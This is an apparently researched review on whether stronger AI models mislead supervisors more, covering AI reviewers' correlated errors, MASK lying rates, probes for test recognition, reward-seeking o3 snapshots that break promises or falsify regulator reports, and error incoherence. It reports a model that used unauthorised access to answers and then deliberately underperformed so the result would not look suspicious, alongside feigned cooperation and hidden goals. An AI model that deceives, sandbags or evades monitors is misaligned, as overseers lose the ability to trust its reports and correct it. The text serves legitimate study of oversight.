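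Complex schemes are harder to carry out without writing down the plan. A model that can plan at most five steps ahead internally, like those trained on star graphs, might have to write out a long scheme, and a supervisor could then read it. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure so that they have to plan in legible text.

The limit offers more protection against some parts of a scheme than others. Carlsmith thinks that deciding to feign cooperation may be fairly easy. A toy calculation in the report assumes that the decision takes ten steps of reasoning, or 0.1% of the 10,000 that the network can perform. Looking for a safe moment to stop cooperating and keeping cover stories consistent under scrutiny are probably harder. A model could therefore make the decision without writing out its reasoning but still need text to carry out the deception. Reading that text helps only if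 it reflects the computation behind the model's actions. The five-step limit also may not apply to newer designs.

### AI help for supervisors

Supervisors can use better AI too. The owner could ask a second model to compare the agent's reports with invoices, bank records and the supplier's emails, which would take a person days. Whether this offsets the agent's greater ability to mislead depends on how accurate the second model is and how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

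Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for two reviewers who judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of those claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.25, the average the researchers measured for models' written answers, 3.25% get past both.

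Pairing models from different families helped little. The researchers used probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Accuracy made more difference. Using probes instead of written answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, entirely because the probes were more accurate. Two reviewers can also never jointly accept more false claims than the better one accepts alone. More capable AI reviewers should therefore help even if they aren't independent, as long as they are better at recognising the relevant kind of falsehood.

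Greater capability may also make models more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that accurate models shared more errors, as did models from the same developer. If the owner checks the agent with the best model available, and the agent runs on the same model or a closely related one, the checker and the agent are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

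Supervisors might also be able to use the agent's own knowledge to check whether its plans are safe. Richens and colleagues suggest doing this with a world model recovered from the agent's choices. The recovered model should be most accurate for agents that are good at reaching distant goals, the ones supervisors most need to check. But a deceptive agent could make the recovered model inaccurate by choosing badly on purpose.

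### When nobody notices

Deception can become less frequent but more successful. Suppose an older agent files 100 false reports a year, and each faces 20 independent reviews with a 5% chance of exposing it. The owner catches about 64 and misses 36. A newer agent files only 50, but each review has just a 0.5% chance of exposing a false report, so the owner catches about 5 and misses 45. The owner has recorded over 90% fewer false reports, even though more went undetected.

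A clean record also becomes weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular report is false, and 20 reviews find nothing wrong. If each review had a 5% chance of exposing a false report and never flagged a true one, the owner should lower that estimate to about 8%. If each had only a 0.5% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. An owner who still assumes the 5% rate after it has dropped to 0.5% will trust the report too much, and might cut back on reviews or give the agent a larger budget.

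Developers face the same problem when they use detected cases to improve a model. Hubinger and colleagues warn that updating an agent after it is caught may not correct its goal. The update could instead improve the agent's planning until the agent no longer makes detectable mistakes. Either change would reduce the number of cases developers find.

An agent that makes ordinary errors, such as miscounting sacks, will make them in tests too, so more testing gives the owner a better estimate of how often they happen. But if an agent behaves well only when it expects a check, more checks that it expects won't improve the owner's estimate of how often it misbehaves.

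## Measurements of whether stronger models mislead supervisors more

Tests of language models don't consistently find that stronger models mislead people more. On a leading test of honesty, larger models in several families lie more often under pressure, partly because the smallest ones lack the knowledge needed to lie. But models of similar ability get very different scores, and some highly capable ones rarely lie. The clearest warning is that an experimental version of OpenAI's o3, after more reinforcement learning, became far more likely to break a promise to its supervisor when it believed that its grader would reward doing so.

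### Telling a lie from a mistake

A test that only checks facts can't distinguish lies from mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore questions each model about the same claim in two ways. Neutral questions establish the model's belief, defined here as the answer it gives consistently when nothing favours a different one. Another prompt pressures the model to say something false. An answer that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, while one that repeats a mistaken belief counts as inaccurate but honest.

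Suppose a coffee shop's private instructions tell a model that the beans may contain traces of nuts, but that it should keep customers from worrying. A customer with an allergy asks about nuts. The model lies if it says there are none, but MASK doesn't count it as lying if the model evades the question by talking about the flavour.

People wrote the test's 1,500 pressure prompts, and AI judges classify the answers. The judges' classifications matched the researchers' own labels in 86% of 150 sampled examples. The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the test's classification in 84% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest.

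Among 27 models from five developers, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs but lie more often. The rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, measured as the share of situations in which a model didn't lie. The models also differ in training methods and release date, so a comparison within the Qwen2.5 family better isolates the effect of parameter count. The table's last column excludes evasions and cases where the model had no consistent belief.

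| Qwen2.5 parameters | Accurate beliefs | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no consistent belief | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21% | 15% | 16% | 69% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 29% | 27% | 26% | 47% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 47% | 34% | 31% | 36% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 39% | 29% | 32% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64% | 48% | 27% | 26% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 64% | 44% | 29% | 27% | 60% |
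| 72 billion | 66% | 49% | 23% | 28% | 68% |

The largest model lied more than three times as often as the smallest. Much of that difference arises because the smallest model seldom both held a consistent belief and answered clearly under pressure. Among clear answers, the share of lies rose much less, from 49% for the smallest model to 68% for the largest.

Repeating each pressure prompt ten times also narrowed the gap. The smallest model lied at least once in 41% of situations and the largest in 62%. Across all the models, the link between compute and lying weakened when Ren and colleagues left out situations in which a model had no consistent belief, and disappeared when they also used ten attempts per prompt.

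Lying doesn't always increase with size. In the Llama 3.1 family, the lying rate was 24% with 8 billion parameters, 44% with 70 billion and 28% with 405 billion. The largest version lied less than the 70-billion-parameter version because it more often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. It also gave honest answers less often, in 22% of situations compared with 27%. Qwen1.5's lying rate also fell, from 48% with 72 billion parameters to 36% with 110 billion.

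It is less clear what these lies show about a model's motives, because most of them serve the instructions in the prompt. A reader commenting on *AISN 49 Superintelligence Strategy*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter that described MASK, objected to calling the results dishonesty. The reader suggested that more capable models might just be better at playing whatever role a prompt implies.

Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that role-playing isn't the whole explanation. They had models choose between outcomes, some honest, such as returning a lost wallet, and others dishonest, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes tended to lie less on MASK.

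Even so, a high lie rate on MASK is only indirect evidence about scheming. A model that deceives a customer on its operator's instructions might never deceive the operator. The test also doesn't count omissions, such as a coffee agent leaving a missed order out of its report. It counts clumsy and convincing lies equally, so the scores don't show whether supervisors would believe larger models more often.

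### Large differences among newer models

Newer models vary widely in how often they lie. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the share of situations in which a model doesn't lie ranges from 42% to 96%. Among models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with written reasoning, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%. These two models come from different developers, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of size.

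The leaderboard does allow some comparisons between models using different amounts of compute to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% without extended reasoning and 82% with it. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 50% with low reasoning effort and 47% with high, a difference within the margin of error. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same as the ordinary one. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make a model more or less honest.

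A forum post, *Smarter Models Lie Less*, compared the leaderboard with three tests of general ability. Models that did better on those tests tended to lie less.

| Test of ability | Correlation with not lying on MASK | 95% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.15 | −0.21 to 0.50 | 28 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.70 | 26 |
| LiveBench | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.71 | 24 |

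This reverses the direction of the original result, but the two comparisons cover different models. Ren and colleagues included many small models, which often lacked a consistent belief to contradict. The leaderboard has more flagship models, whose developers may have put very different amounts of effort into honesty. The post warns that another factor, such as the amount of training on human feedback, could produce the correlation. It also criticizes the leaderboard for rewarding evasion. According to Scale Labs, models evade or lack a belief in about 25% to 35% of cases.

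*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a later replication, found that most of the seven newer models lied at least as often as the original trend with compute would predict. Two were much more honest than predicted, and their beliefs were also among the most accurate. The preview doesn't give the scores or identify the two models.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that Grok Code Fast 1, a recent xAI release, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, well above the company's own limit of 50%. xAI explained that it didn't expect people to use this coding model widely as a general assistant.

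Researchers can make a model more honest without changing its size. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it writes. The most effective one raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on MASK from 54% to 81%. Ren and colleagues got smaller gains with a simpler method. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised Llama-2's score by 12 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter version and 9 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

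These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest claim in *AI Deception*, which describes deception as an "intrinsic companion" of advanced intelligence that developers can't remove without damaging a model's abilities. Some capable models seldom lie, at least on MASK. However, a good score would be weaker evidence of honesty if the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

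### Recognising a test

Two studies of whether larger models are better at recognising tests reached opposite conclusions using nearly the same method. In both, researchers recorded models' internal activity on 203 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use. They used the average difference in activity within the pairs as a probe, a direction in the network's activity. They then measured how well the probe separated 400 new prompts into tests and ordinary use.

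The score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random prompt from one group above a random prompt from the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the probes' scores rose with size along a power law, which would allow forecasts for larger models. But they left the Qwen family out of the main analysis. Its scores didn't rise with size, which they thought might be because the models had seen test material in training. Leaving Qwen out makes the trend look more regular than it is. The largest Gemma 3 model, which they kept, was also an outlier.

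In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested Qwen2.5 directly for signs that it had memorised the prompts and found none. Manek also covered more model sizes within each family and asked the models whether each prompt came from a test or from ordinary use.

| Model | Parameters | Probe's AUROC | Accuracy when asked directly |
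|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

As model size increases, the probe's score rises, falls and then partly recovers in Qwen2.5, while both measures fall in Gemma 2. These results are good evidence against a universal law, at least for models of these sizes on this set of prompts.

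The best layer to probe also changed with model size. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the probe worked best near the last layer, while in the two largest it worked best near the first. A monitor designed for a small model could therefore read the wrong layers of a larger one.

Neither set of probe scores shows that a model uses the distinction, and both might partly reflect the wording of the prompts.

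Fan and colleagues (2025), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that reasoning models recognised tests 16% more often than other models, and that larger models were substantially more likely to change their behaviour in response.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises several more direct examples from reports on newer models. During its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled attempts in which neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning became more common as training continued. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the model must have been using it. Both findings concern training rather than model size.

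In a test of Claude Mythos, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model predicted what a supervisor would notice and acted to avoid it, although one incident doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

### Doing what the grader rewards

A model whose goal is to do good work and one whose goal is only a high score behave the same as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They call the tendency to act on such beliefs reward-seeking.

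The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, because a model that is simply told what the grader prefers may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so they gave the copies no examples to imitate.

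If R₁ is the rate of double quotation marks when the grader supposedly prefers them, and R₂ is the rate when users supposedly do, the measure of reward-seeking is

gap = ln( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A model that sides with neither has a gap of zero. Rates of 70% and 30% give a gap of 1.7 in the grader's favour, and reversed rates give −1.7.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases. But on three of four coding tests, it indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

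They then tested four snapshots of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The network stayed the same size, and only the amount of training increased. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

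Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
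|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was the most honest of all when it believed honesty would earn a reward, and by far the least honest when it believed the opposite. In both cases, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the reverse of what the grader rewarded. A similar difference appeared in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

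Passing an honesty test is therefore weak evidence of how such a model would behave when it expects a different grader or no grader. Reading its reasoning might not reveal the problem either. On another set of tests, the early and late snapshots mentioned a grader in nearly the same share of transcripts, 30% to 32%.

These results don't show how the released o3 would behave, because the snapshots had no safety training. The researchers examined several alternative explanations for the change, including that later snapshots were better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for it.

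Training that rewards cheating can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared two models with versions of them that had learned to cheat on coding tests. When choosing between two styles of Python code, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

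Reinforcement learning also seems to have caused much of the growth in the length of tasks that agents complete. If so, the same training may make models both more capable and more inclined to please their graders. An inclination to please graders is a narrower danger than a hidden long-term goal, since a model could have no goal beyond its next score. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish such a model from one that pleases its grader to protect some other goal.

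### Consistent errors and erratic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that when advanced models fail at hard tasks, their failures are more likely to be erratic than to serve a consistent wrong goal. They test this by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error.

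If the right order is 40 sacks of coffee and an agent always orders 50, all of its error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it orders 30 half the time and 50 the other half, its average is right, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. An agent that alternates between 40 and 60 has an incoherence of 0.5.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked the same question about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time.

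Harder tasks also take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors were also less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but incoherence stayed about the same or rose on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

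A model's incoherence can rise even when its answers become less erratic overall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a larger one has 10 of each. The larger model's answers vary less and are much closer to the truth, but its incoherence is 50%, compared with 20% for the small model.

A more controlled experiment supported the same conclusion. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

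If this holds for stronger models, an agent's failures on long tasks would look more like industrial accidents than a sustained plot. Supervisors could then catch many failures by running a task several times and comparing the results. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging is less useful for actions an agent can't undo, and it doesn't reduce bias.

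A model that behaves inconsistently could still have a hidden goal, though. In the example by Hubinger and colleagues, an agent with a hidden goal did best by acting at random when it couldn't tell whether it was still in training. The measure would count much of that calculated behaviour as incoherence.

The late o3 snapshot also shows that a stronger tendency to mislead can be quite consistent. For a yes-or-no outcome such as breaking a promise, a model that does the wrong thing in a share p of attempts has a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its incoherence is 1 − p. At the snapshot's rate of 87%, incoherence is only 13%, and it would be even lower if the rate varied between tasks.

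The two studies tested different kinds of failure, so their results are compatible. Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with a clear right answer, for which they believe training had rewarded the right thing. Højmark and colleagues set up a conflict between what the grader rewarded and what the developer wanted. Hägele and colleagues expect that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors will come to dominate as models become more capable.
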